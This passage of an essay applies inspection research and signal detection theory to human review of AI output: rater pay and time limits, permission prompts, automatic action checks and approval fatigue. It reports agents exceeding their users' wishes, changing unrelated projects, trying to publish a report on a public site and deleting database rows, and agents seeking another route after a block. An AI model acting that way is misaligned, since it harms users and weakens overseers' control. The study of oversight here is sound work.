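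The last condition held more reliably for the parts than for the people who made them. A shaft is the same thickness whether or not anyone measures it. But men on piecework, who could lose money when an inspector rejected their parts, had a reason to hide faults, as did outside suppliers. Random samples and inspectors independent of production offered some protection. They would help much less with Babbage's adulterated tea, because a buyer can inspect the colour of every leaf and still accept bad tea that the seller has made to look good.

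## Why people miss rare faults in routine checking

An unskilled inspector with a go/no-go gauge can tell a good shaft from a bad one if he uses the gauge properly on every shaft. The third premise of the argument from Ford's factories is that people who repeat a simple check on mostly sound items fail to do this and miss the rare fault. They could miss it because the check is simple, because there are many items or because faults are rare. Only the simplicity of the check follows directly from dividing the work.

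### How many faults inspectors find

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, have reviewed studies of inspection going back to the 1950s. See, Drury and colleagues, in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, put the typical error rate at 20% to 30%, a figure from work in the 1970s by the engineer Colin Drury. Error rates as low as one in 1,000, a figure they take from Swain and Guttmann (1983), occur mainly in very simple accept-or-reject checks. (Kujawińska and Vogt (2015), in *Human Factors in Visual Quality Control*, credit Swain and Guttmann with a figure of 3–10% for simple checks, which looks like a misreading of 10⁻³.)

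Kujawińska and Vogt also list results from real inspections:

| Inspection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Soldering | 45–100% |
| Aircraft landing gear | 57–98% |
| Aircraft, visual inspection | 68% |
| Undersea structures and pipelines | 53% |
| Highway bridges | 52% |

Inspectors in some factories did worse. Purswell and Hoag's *Strategies for Improving Visual Inspection Performance* cites one study in which detection rates were between 27% and 38%, and another in which they were between 32% and 65%.

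Inspectors differ greatly in accuracy, and employers have no good way to pick the best. A Sandia team collected data from more than 1,000 airport baggage screeners and tried tests of visual search, spatial reasoning and general intelligence. No test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

The complexity of the item also matters. Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, describes a study by Douglas Harris in which inspectors found fewer defects in equipment with more parts. In another study, people inspecting circuit boards also found fewer defects on the complex ones, even when they set their own pace, so a lack of time to search complex items may not fully explain the result.

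Inspectors also catch more faults when they know where to look. Kujawińska and Vogt tracked 4,165 defects in a circuit-board factory over 32 weeks. Workers at the first two inspection points caught about 80% of assembly and soldering defects, which occurred in known places, but only 31% of impurities, which could be anywhere. The true figures may be lower, because the factory could count only the defects that someone eventually found.

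A second inspector usually helps. In a laboratory test that Purswell and Hoag report, one inspector missed between 9% and 16% of faulty items, depending on the conditions. Two inspectors missed none in two of the three conditions and 2.8% in the third. The gain can be smaller in a factory. Embrey gives an example in which a first inspection of ball bearings found 63% of the defects and a second found another 16%, which was only 43% of those remaining. *The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) attributes this kind of decline to the lower fault rate after each inspection, because people detect a smaller share of faults when there are fewer of them. The remaining faults are probably also harder to see.

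### Sensitivity and criterion

An inspector can catch more faults simply by rejecting more items. For *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, the psychologist Judi See had 82 inspectors from American nuclear weapons sites examine 140 parts. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones.

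Signal detection theory distinguishes between a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones and their readiness to reject items. In this theory, each item arouses some degree of suspicion, and faulty items arouse more on average. Suspicion varies within both kinds, so some sound items look worse than some faulty ones. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of item, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an item.

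Sensitivity can be calculated from the hit rate *H* and the false alarm rate *F*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. For the weapons inspectors, *d′* was about 1.4. If they had demanded more evidence, so that they rejected only 5% of acceptable parts, they would have caught just 41% of the defective ones. Their eyesight and effort would have been the same.

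The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each kind of error costs. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the reviewer should reject an item when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one, where

β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

If suspicion averages zero for sound items, the reviewer should reject anything above *d′*/2 + (ln β)/*d′*. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, who is better at telling faulty from sound than the weapons inspectors were:

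| Share of items faulty | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 84% | 16% |

When faults become rare, and missing one is still as bad as rejecting a sound item, the hit rate that minimizes errors falls from 84% to 10%, even though the reviewer is as able and attentive as before. In a batch of 1,000 items, ten of them faulty, a reviewer who kept the old criterion would catch eight or nine faults but wrongly reject about 157 sound items. A reviewer who adopted the new criterion would catch one fault and wrongly reject about one sound item every two batches. That reviewer would make between nine and ten errors per batch, only slightly fewer than the ten that would result from approving everything.

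This reviewer approves more than 99.8% of items but is not rubber-stamping them, because a faulty item is about 200 times as likely to be rejected as a sound one. The reviewer is still of little use if a miss does serious harm. If a miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the best hit rate rises to 44%. If it does as much harm as 99, that exactly offsets the rarity of faults, and the reviewer should again catch 84% of them. But an organisation that wants this hit rate has to accept 157 false alarms for every eight or nine faults caught, unless it can improve the reviewer's sensitivity.

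### The decline of vigilance

Attention can also fail. During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they kept watch. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory, where volunteers watched a pointer moving round a dial in even steps and reported the occasional double step. According to Purswell and Hoag, the error rates in the four half-hours of a two-hour session were 15.7%, 25.8%, 26.8% and 28.0%. Most of the increase came between the first and second half-hours. A five-minute break after each half-hour prevented the decline in performance, even if people did something else during the break instead of resting.

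Psychologists disagreed about whether the decline happened at work. In 1969, Smith and Lucaccini argued that nobody had demonstrated it in industry. They thought laboratory volunteers lost interest because their task was essentially meaningless. Belt (1971), whose experiment Embrey describes, gave the same people an ordinary vigilance task and a realistic simulation of factory inspection. Their performance declined on the vigilance task but stayed constant in the simulation. Belt thought they were more motivated to do the inspection, but the only evidence for this was their own comments.

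Factory data from the same year suggest that the decline can happen at work. Purswell and Hoag report that the error rate of people inspecting metal parts varied between 5.3% and 12.0% over two hours, and found this consistent with Mackworth's results. But tiredness doesn't always make inspectors miss more. At one inspection point in the factory Kujawińska and Vogt studied, the night shift caught 62% of soldering defects and the first shift 41%, while at another point the night shift caught 3% and the first shift 13%.

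Some of the decline in detection during laboratory sessions may come from changing expectations rather than lost attention. Colquhoun and Baddeley showed in the 1960s that volunteers often began a session expecting too many signals. As they learned that signals were rare, they would have needed more evidence before reporting one, and so would have missed more of them.

### When faults are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner ran the best-known experiment on rarity, reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

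Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, suspected that people miss many rare targets because they press the wrong key by accident. People who answer "nothing there" nearly every time get into a rhythm and may press the key before they can stop themselves. When volunteers could correct their last answer, the effect of rarity largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many targets in a more realistic baggage search, even when they could correct their answers. Accidental key presses therefore seem to explain misses in simple searches better than in difficult ones.

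Studies of industrial inspection mostly agree that people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rarer. Harris gave each of four groups of inspectors items with a different defect rate, and the groups with fewer defects caught a smaller share of them. Baker and Schuck later calculated *d′*, a measure of sensitivity, from the same data, found no significant difference between the groups, and concluded that Harris was wrong. Embrey thought each side was right by its own measure, and that inspectors caught a smaller share of the rarer defects because they had adjusted their criterion for calling an item defective to suit the defect rate. He also noted that Baker and Schuck had assumed bell curves of equal width without checking, so their result doesn't prove that sensitivity stayed the same.

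The effect of rarity is less consistent in other studies. In an experiment by Fox and Haslegrave, inspectors caught a larger share of faulty screws when faults were more common, but only if the screws were stationary and not moving past on a conveyor. Embrey suspected that the conveyor's speed, 52 feet a minute, had masked the effect. In a simulated inspection of ball bearings, by contrast, rarity mattered only at a high speed of 240 items a minute.

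When faults are rare, a reviewer may also look less carefully, which is different from looking carefully but demanding more evidence of a fault. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when looking less carefully makes sense. In its example, a reviewer checks a financial statement drafted by an AI. Looking up a line takes three minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the statements contain an error.

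The reviewer in the experiment was an AI model. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. At these costs, even a single lookup would be worthwhile only if more than about 1.6% of the statements contained an error. When the model was given the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, although not exactly as the theory predicted. The same calculation applies to anyone whose time has other uses, but the experiment is not evidence about how people behave.

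At some point faults become too rare for human inspection to be worthwhile. See and colleagues note that in factories that achieve one defect in a million, people are ineffective at finding defects, and engineers instead look for signs that the manufacturing process has changed.

### Automation bias

Unlike an inspector's gauge, an AI system often recommends an answer. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some also had an automated aid that usually alerted them to events that needed a response. When the aid missed an event, these students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, about two-thirds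 followed it.

If an aid is right 99 times in 100, the absence of an alert is good evidence that nothing is wrong, so a busy person may reasonably spend less time on the gauges. The students who followed a false instruction are a clearer case of bias, because they had been taught that the gauges were reliable.

People checking AI outputs also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

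In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's judgements of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs, which gives a *d′* of about 1.1. About a quarter of the judgements contained a planted error, so rarity cannot explain these misses. Many of the errors were probably hard to recognise.

The experts were not very easy to mislead, however. They revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, and 17% of those revisions were in the wrong direction, or about eleven ratings out of 312. Neither this experiment nor the one with doctors shows how many of the misses came from automation bias. Measuring that would require a comparison with people who judged the same material without an AI's suggestion.

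When the AI was correct, the experts revised their ratings slightly less often, in 17% of cases. Seeing the AI's judgement seldom changed their minds, whether it was right or wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* points out that catching errors depends on the overseer's ability to act on them as well as detect them.

Automation can also make inspection duller. See and colleagues expect vigilance to decline more if a machine finds the defects and a person only monitors the machine, because the person no longer takes an active part.

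### Telling inattention from a high criterion

Misses can come from inattention or from a reasonable response to rarity and incentives, and the hit rate alone does not show which. Suppose a reviewer who would normally catch 84% of faults, with a false alarm rate of 16%, approves every second item without looking. Both rates halve, to 42% and 8%. Another reviewer with the same ability looks at every item but demands more evidence before flagging a fault. This reviewer also catches 42% of faults, but with a false alarm rate of only 1.4%.

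An organisation needs both rates to choose a remedy. Breaks can help a reviewer who has stopped looking. In a worked example by Purswell and Hoag, inspectors caught 85% of defects in their first half-hour and 60% after that. With a five-minute break every half-hour, they would inspect for 55 fewer minutes a day but finish 16.2 lots instead of 14.5. They would finish more because more accurate inspectors could check a smaller sample from each lot.

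Breaks would do little for a reviewer who demands too much evidence before rejecting an item. That reviewer needs a reason to reject more, such as a higher penalty for misses, a lower penalty for false alarms or better information about how common faults are. In Embrey's own experiments, people adjusted their criterion when the fault rate changed between sessions, if they got feedback. They could also adjust when it changed during a session, if they were warned. Managers can also raise the apparent fault rate by adding known errors, though this tends to increase false alarms too.

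Inspectors' criterion for rejecting an item often depends on what the organisation tells them and what other people want from them. In one textile factory that Embrey describes, some inspectors rejected 53% of the fabric and others in the same group only 13%. Nobody had told some of them that the specification allowed a tolerance of three millimetres. In a hosiery factory, inspectors with vague standards had to decide whether defective items were worth mending. The menders, who earned much more when the answer was yes, pressured the inspectors, and the inspectors passed nearly every defective item as mendable.

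More training in spotting defects would not have removed that pressure. The 13.6% hit rate in Anthropic's study of permission prompts could likewise come from inattention, a high threshold for flagging commands, or difficulty recognising dangerous ones.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using signal detection theory to study people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors, and they separate people's sensitivity to errors from how readily they report an error on given evidence. The task, the system and the person can each affect either one.

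The paper also applies the theory to unfair outputs, which is harder because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can count hits and false alarms, because it is unclear which outputs are faulty. Two overseers with different standards would disagree about a decision even if they were equally perceptive and equally ready to object. The paper offers a way to analyse oversight but does not measure how well people do it.

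### Is the simplicity of the task to blame?

Most of the evidence suggests that simple checks improve accuracy. Error rates are lowest for the simplest checks, and people find fewer defects in complex items. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) lists searching for one defect at a time among the recommended practices. Dividing an inspection into small tasks would produce this kind of search.

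Simplicity may still make it harder to keep paying attention. Embrey thought findings about vigilance were most likely to apply to inspection when the work was long and unstimulating and the defects were rare, particularly if they were also simple. But Belt's volunteers kept up their performance on a realistic inspection task, which suggests people can pay attention to repetitive work if they see some point in it.

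The number of items matters mainly because it limits the time for each one. Drury compared studies of coins, glass bottles, food and sheet glass, and found that inspectors with more time per item rejected more of the faulty items but also more of the sound ones. He explained this by dividing inspection into a search and a decision. An inspector in a hurry runs out of time before seeing the fault, and so never applies the criterion for rejecting the item. The number of faults per hour seems to matter less. Colquhoun found in 1961 that detection depended on the share of events that were signals, not on how often signals came.

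Dividing the work could cause reviewers to miss faults by making faults rarer for each of them. Suppose one report in ten contains a mistake, which is equally likely to be in any of its ten sections. Someone who checks whole reports will encounter a mistake in one report out of ten, on average. If ten people each check one section of every report, each of them will encounter a mistake in only one section out of a hundred. They have less to search, which should help, but they may come to expect that nothing is wrong.

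## How far has review of AI been divided into small checks?

An organisation that reviewed AI outputs the way Ford made magnetos would split each review into small pieces, write a rule for each piece and hire people who needed to know only their own rule. The fourth premise of the argument from Ford's factories is that organisations are already doing this. The work that comes closest is rating AI models' answers for pay and approving AI agents' commands one at a time.

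### Timed rating

The most detailed recent account of rating work in the United States is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people who train, test and moderate AI systems, and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. One woman, who checked facts all day for Google projects, said she felt "like a factory worker for knowledge." She had five minutes for each task, and her employer closely monitored her times.

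Employers set an estimated time per task for 69% of the people surveyed, and more than half of them said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. One rater had to decide whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video might last three hours, but the rater earned nothing for time beyond the five minutes allowed. Another rater had five minutes to read an essay-length answer, grade it and write feedback.

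Ford's managers would have considered the raters' job only half divided, because the raters' employers have cut the time allowed without reducing the work to match. The inspector at Ford's piston-and-rod bench had about eleven seconds, but he only had to check a pin and two screws. A rater who sees 3% of a video will miss most of its faults, even if each fault is easy to recognise.

Written instructions are meant to give raters a common standard, as gauges did for factory inspectors. Only 15% of the people surveyed thought their training was highly effective, and 36% thought it was not effective. About 46% said that, at least several times a week, they received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The study's headline figure of 87% for this question seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". One worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover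 the range of answers they had to rate. An inspector with a poor gauge can still measure every part the same way, but raters whose instructions do not cover a case have to make up their own standards, which may differ.

Google's contractors who rated AI answers were once told to "please skip this task" if they lacked expertise in a subject such as coding or mathematics, according to Android Authority. In late 2024, AWU-CWA and TechEquity report, Google began encouraging raters to rate the parts they understood. Someone who cannot follow a mathematical proof might then rate it on its grammar.

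The survey is better evidence of how employers organise the work than of how well people do it, because nobody measured how many faults the respondents missed. The union also recruited people through social media and workers' networks, so those with complaints were probably more likely to answer. But job adverts from 2026 describe similar conditions. Revature's *Entry Level Super Rater* asks for the judgement of an experienced reviewer and says all the work is "on a timer". *AI Evaluators for Gemini (US only)* offers $20 an hour to people who can stay accurate "across repetitive review tasks".

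### Doctors, lawyers and programmers as raters

AI developers also pay much more for specialists. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertises an average rate of $86 an hour. That is nearly six times the median in the union's survey. The contractors include lawyers, doctors and financial consultants, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). They use a detailed rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, to grade a model's attempts at tasks such as writing a legal brief or a financial memo.

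Fortune calls the tasks "micro-tasks", but a legal brief is a whole piece of professional work, which is a serious objection to the premise that review has been divided into small checks. As models attempt harder work, developers need more skilled raters, and the high wages suggest that they know it. Babbage would have expected them to pay for a lawyer's judgement only where the check required it. The rubric replaces part of that judgement, since someone else has decided what to look for, but the rater still needs to know enough law to recognise whether the brief contains it.

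But hiring specialists does not guarantee that the job uses their skills, as with the Swiss watchmaker who worked at a drill press for Ford. At GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, generalists start at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, earn $20 or more for the same kind of work, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025). A rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had looked for experts in particular areas of biology and then given them the same tasks as people without degrees.

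Pay is only a rough guide to the skill a check needs. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed advertised rates from $24 to $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance. These are the job board's own figures, and the category is broad, so the best-paid and worst-paid jobs may involve very different work.

Paid rating outwardly resembles Ford's system because it is a separate job with a time limit and written rules. But employers have not consistently made the judgement itself simpler, and only some of them hire people who can make it.

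### Approving commands one at a time

A permission prompt is a much smaller check. The work is divided this way because the agent acts one command at a time, not because a manager wanted to save on wages. The person answering the prompt is often a skilled programmer.

In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, only 143 of 1,053 testers refused the planted dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they answer more of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes approval fatigue among users of agents.

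Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143, and would still have approved more than 870. Part of the decline may also reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't explain how the research company chose when to plant the command. Testers who clicked without reading would have got through more prompts, so the late results may include more of them.

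Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that judges each action before the agent carries it out, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the results:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
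| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one command that the check had allowed.

The testers added even less than their poor overall record would suggest. They refused only six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If they had refused these as often as other commands, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the check were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so the testers did little to make up for the check's failures.

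These numbers may not apply directly to programmers at work, because the testers had none of their own work at risk and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the testers could reject them without knowing what the user wanted.

Real cases often depend on what the user wanted. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A user knows whether a request to tidy up some code was meant to include overwriting its history, so a user who read every prompt could add more than the testers did. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

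The check blocked 89% of the harmful actions in the study. Anthropic's August article, which justified making the check the default, gives no false alarm rate for that study. The check could have reached 89% by blocking many harmless actions too, but this is unlikely, because in the earlier test it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. The programmer Simon Willison accepted in August 2026 that the check was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

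Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found harm as serious as deleting rows from a working company database in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose between the two, and if they followed Anthropic's advice to approve high-stakes actions by hand, the manual sessions would have had more opportunities for serious harm.

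### How programmers avoid the small checks

Unlike Ford's workers, who could not enlarge their own jobs, programmers can stop an agent from asking about every command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed the agent to run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice let it do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. Claude Code's 97% approval rate therefore covers only the commands that users had not already allowed to run without a prompt.

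Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 programmers and other software workers between June and August 2026 about how they handled permission requests from AI agents. They then surveyed 115 people, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. One interviewee complained that approving everything defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the survey, 34% skimmed requests and 21% approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time.

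About 77% of these people looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when a request was unexpected. Many of the approvals may thus be a reasonable way to save attention for risky commands. But that works only if users notice that a command is risky, which requires reading the prompt.

People were probably less careful than their answers suggest. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone work. They also recruited people through contacts and online forums, so the percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

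Their main warning is about how companies use the approvals. Someone who clicks "allow" fifty times may be tired or late for a deadline, and may not want the agent to do the same thing again without asking. Some researchers have proposed systems that learn from a user's past decisions which permissions to grant. A system that learned from approvals given without thought would keep granting those permissions automatically.

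### Prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its commands. A plan covers more than a command and so gives the user more to object to, which means the difference in rates does not show that people review better when they make fewer, larger decisions. If a task takes 16 commands and the user has a 3% chance of rejecting each, the chance of rejecting at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%, the same as the rate for plans. Real rejections probably cluster in a few troublesome tasks, which would make the figure for commands lower.

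Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Rejecting it at that stage wastes little work, since the agent has not yet carried it out. Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans, so its figures do not show whether people would catch a larger share of such steps when reviewing plans.

Still, some faults are visible only in a larger unit of work. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project and gave it access to a whole workspace. The agent changed other projects too. It had permission for everything it did, and each change might have looked harmless in its own approval prompt. To see the fault, the user had to compare the changes with the task. A plan makes that comparison easier because it describes the work in terms closer to the user's request.

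A plan, by contrast, may not include the command that does the damage. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public website. The user could hardly have rejected that step in advance, because the agent added it only after the upload failed.

Larger decisions have not worked better in every experiment. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, while others wrote general policies in advance. The policies blocked less of the agent's overreach than approval of each action did. People had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running, and a person then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. In a study by Zhou and colleagues, 48 people preferred to confirm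 an agent's work partway through a task rather than only at the end, but this does not show that they caught more errors.

Experienced users seem to watch an agent's work as a whole and step in when something looks wrong, rather than check each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic showing that they approve actions automatically more often than beginners do, but also interrupt the agent more often. How often they interrupt does not show whether they do so at the right moments.

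### Reviewing finished work

Many people see an agent's work only when it is complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they had accepted its work without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards, including one who discovered that an AI had cited a nonexistent article. One participant had checked the work closely at first but stopped once it seemed good.

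The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent to write the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, and in another third it had a fault that the supplied tests exposed. In the rest it had a silent fault, which those tests did not catch. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Two tasks in three began with a fault, so the misses had little to do with rarity. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, so they weren't rubber-stamping. But in 23 cases the checking was too general to reveal the fault. For example, they reran the supplied example or told the agent to check its own code.

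One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the example again would not reveal this, and neither would testing a cancelled charge. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The difficult part of the review was thinking of that test, but in five cases people produced results that exposed a fault and still did not recognise it.

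Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The job therefore still required programming skill, which familiarity with the tool did not replace. The supplied tests were accurate but narrow, like a gauge that measures a shaft's thickness but cannot detect a crack. Many participants took passing them to show more than the tests had checked.

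People may also check less carefully after a single success. When a silent fault came straight after a fault that the tests had exposed, people fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. But it fits the interviews, and would mean that attention can lapse without hundreds of repetitions.

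Like Anthropic's testers, the participants had little at stake, as one of them said. The two studies' hit rates are not comparable, because Anthropic's testers had to refuse a command on sight, while these participants had to find and repair a fault with no time limit. Breaks might help someone answering their sixtieth prompt, but they would not help a beginner think of testing a refund.

### Experts with too much to review

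Some organisations have not divided review of AI work into smaller checks. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, describe experts in New Zealand who receive whole reports, proposals and presentations that colleagues generated with AI, often on subjects those colleagues do not know well. A colleague can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes. The expert then spends hours correcting and rewriting it, and is responsible for the result.

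Tate and Yang estimate that the author of a draft used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but that the author now does less than 20% and the reviewer more than 80%. One full-time reviewer could once keep up with four full-time authors, whereas a single author now produces enough work for four reviewers. An organisation that kept the same staff would need its reviewers to work sixteen times as fast, or its authors to produce much less than they could. Some reviewers cope by approving documents without fully reviewing them.

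This evidence comes from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, and the 80% and 20% are rough estimates, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. In this example, overload alone led skilled people with varied, undivided work to approve documents they had not properly checked.

Tate and Yang also warn that overloaded experts burn out and resign, and that organisations may replace them with junior colleagues who trust AI more and sign its work off quickly. As in Ford's factories, a less skilled and presumably lower-paid person would then hold the job. But Ford simplified the job before he gave it to an unskilled man, whereas the review would be as difficult as before. The quick approvals could also make the junior reviewer look more productive than the expert.

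### When a machine takes over the check

The argument from Ford's factories is that a person ends up approving everything without looking. It omits the possibility that machines will do the smallest checks instead of the person. Claude Code's automatic check has already taken over most permission decisions, as machines took over the testing of carbon blocks in the telephone industry.

Those machines needed exact limits, but Claude Code's check uses written rules and the user's messages to decide whether an action goes beyond what the user wanted. Companies can therefore automate checks that nobody can reduce to a measurement. Errors in such a check are harder to detect, because it has no equivalent of the master gauge that Halsey kept to test his other gauges.

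Rating work may also be automated. Longreads, introducing journalist Josh Dzieza's reporting on people who train AI, expects each such job to last only until machines can imitate it. In the union's survey, 36% of workers believed they were training AI to take their own jobs. The demand for specialists suggests that developers still need people for harder checks, though it does not show for how long.

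Automating the small check changes what is left for people to review. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check blocks 89% of the dangerous ones and 0.4% of the rest, the rates from Anthropic's two tests. It would block about 49 actions, nine of them dangerous. If a person then reviewed the blocked actions, nearly one in five would be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 of all the actions, and there would be time to look at each. In practice, when an action is blocked, Claude Code usually looks for another way to do the task, and it returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Either way, about one of the ten dangerous actions would go ahead without anyone seeing it.

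## What changes when the output is hard to evaluate

Suppose a company that makes bolts asks a consultancy whether to build a second factory. An AI system drafts a 40-page report that recommends building it, and someone at the consultancy must approve the report before the client sees it. An inspector with a go/no-go gauge can check one of the client's bolts in a few seconds. The report is a hard-to-evaluate output, meaning that the reviewer cannot establish its quality with a test fixed in advance, or with much less work than writing it would take.

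The argument from Ford's factories depends on a person being able to check an AI's report much as an inspector checks a bolt. Factory inspectors needed little skill when they had a written standard, a quick test, faults they could find by examining one part at a time, and parts that nobody had made to deceive them. Each of these conditions can fail when a person checks an AI's report.

### No agreed specification

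A drawing gives the acceptable dimensions of a bolt, so two inspectors with good gauges will nearly always agree on whether it passes. But two experienced consultants can read the same report carefully and still disagree about whether it is good enough. One may reject it because it ignores the client's competitors, while the other may accept it because the client never asked about them.

Experts can disagree widely when they have no common specification. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, asked 48 editors and board members of academic journals to sort short descriptions of management research into four grades. The correct grade was the standing of the journal that had published the work. The experts were right 36% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Their agreement with one another was 0.047, on a scale where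 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would be right.

The experts agreed more, at about 0.31, on a measure that accounts for how far apart two grades are. They roughly agreed on which ideas were better, and part of their disagreement was about where to draw the line between grades, which is called the criterion in signal detection theory.

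This was a harsh test because the descriptions left out the methods and results, and a journal's standing is an imperfect measure of quality. But reviewers don't agree much in ordinary peer review either. Gong and colleagues cite an analysis of 48 studies that put agreement between reviewers at 0.17.

A standard can exist even if nobody has written it down. Gong and colleagues also trained small AI models on about 4,500 examples of ideas and the journals that had published them. The best of these models graded 59% of the same descriptions correctly, while eleven leading models that worked from written criteria averaged 31%. The consultancy could try training a model on reports that its partners had accepted or rejected. But the model would learn which reports the partners liked, and those may not be the ones whose advice turned out to be good.

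### Faults visible only in the whole

An inspector can check a bolt by itself because an engineer has already worked out what size it must be for the machine to run. Nobody has set such a requirement for each section of the report. Suppose the section on sales expects the company to win customers by cutting prices, while the section on profits assumes prices stay the same. Each section could be sound by itself, but a recommendation based on both would be unreliable.

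If the report has ten sections, there are 45 pairs of sections that could contradict each other. Ten reviewers who each check one section will never see both sections of a pair. With two sections per reviewer, the consultancy would need 45 reviewers to cover every pair, and nine of them would read each section. One person who reads the whole report has a chance of noticing all the contradictions if they remember the earlier sections when they reach the later ones.

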